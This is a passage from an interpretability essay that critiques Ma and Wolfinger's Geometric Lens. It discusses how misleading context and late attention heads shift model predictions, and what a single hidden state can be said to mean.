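Part of the improvement may come from disabling harmful attention heads. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models wrongly labelled examples before a classification question. GPT-J's accuracy averaged 37.4% over 14 datasets. It rose to 47.6% when they removed only the attention heads after layer 16, and to 47.7% when they removed the later layers altogether. Removing only the later feed-forward blocks gave 38.0%. In GPT-NeoX, however, removing late heads slightly lowered accuracy.

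The Geometric Lens likewise prevents late heads from copying "Lyon" into the last position, so its success could come from blocking this copying as much as from what the state at layer 20 contains. Cutting attention only to the misleading sentence, while keeping attention to the Louvre, would help separate the two effects. Feed-forward blocks may also contribute to the wrong answer. *When Context Misleads* (2026) identified neurons in layers 33 to 35 of Qwen3-4B that activate more strongly on misleading examples and directly favour the misleading answer.

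### Does a hidden state have one exact meaning?

The Geometric Lens measures what the rest of the model would predict from a state if it received no further context. In training, only the first token of a text has nothing else to attend to, and its state never contains information from other tokens. The lens therefore runs the remaining layers on a kind of state that doesn't occur in training, one that contains information from other tokens but can attend only to itself. It also raises the token's attention weight on itself to 1. If a head normally gives the token a weight of 0.1, this makes the token's contribution ten times as large.

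The remaining layers can also add information, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that their method does not prove that the inserted state contained everything the model then produces. With the Geometric Lens, a state might contain "Louvre" and the fact that the sentence needs a city, and a later feed-forward block might supply "Paris". The reading would be the same if the state already contained "Paris".

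A single hidden state can also yield different answers to different prompts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took GPT-J's hidden state for a word or name and inserted it into prompts that asked for different facts about it. For fruits, the model produced the outside colour in 71% of cases and the inside colour in 38%, averaged over layers. Trained linear classifiers identified them in about 36% and 37% of cases. Since the prompt determines which fact the model produces, there is no special reason to treat the token it produces with no prompt as the state's exact meaning.

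Some of a state's content may concern later tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for such content with the Jacobian lens. They average the derivatives of the final hidden states with respect to an earlier one, over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later positions. This estimates which words a state makes more likely across many contexts. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens's readings included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Geometric Lens could easily miss such content, because after the cut a state can affect only the prediction at its own position. *PatchLens* (2026) similarly warns that, with the logit lens, information a model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

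Ma and Wolfinger argue that their reading is the ground truth because the model alone determines it, without training data or a second prompt. But the logit lens also gives a single answer for every state and needs no training, and they consider it inaccurate. Ma concedes that confirming a lens as the ground truth is circular, since it requires already knowing the ground truth. It would be more informative to intervene, for example by changing a state so that the lens returns "Rome" instead of "Paris" and checking whether the model's answer changes too. Ma and Wolfinger leave interventions to future work.

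### The part left to explain

Ma and Wolfinger can calculate each displacement, and their lens can show that the prediction changed from "Paris" to "Lyon" after a certain layer. Neither the calculation nor the lens explains why a head attended to "Lyon". The formula for Δ takes the attention weights and the other tokens' hidden states as given, and those hidden states have themselves been displaced.
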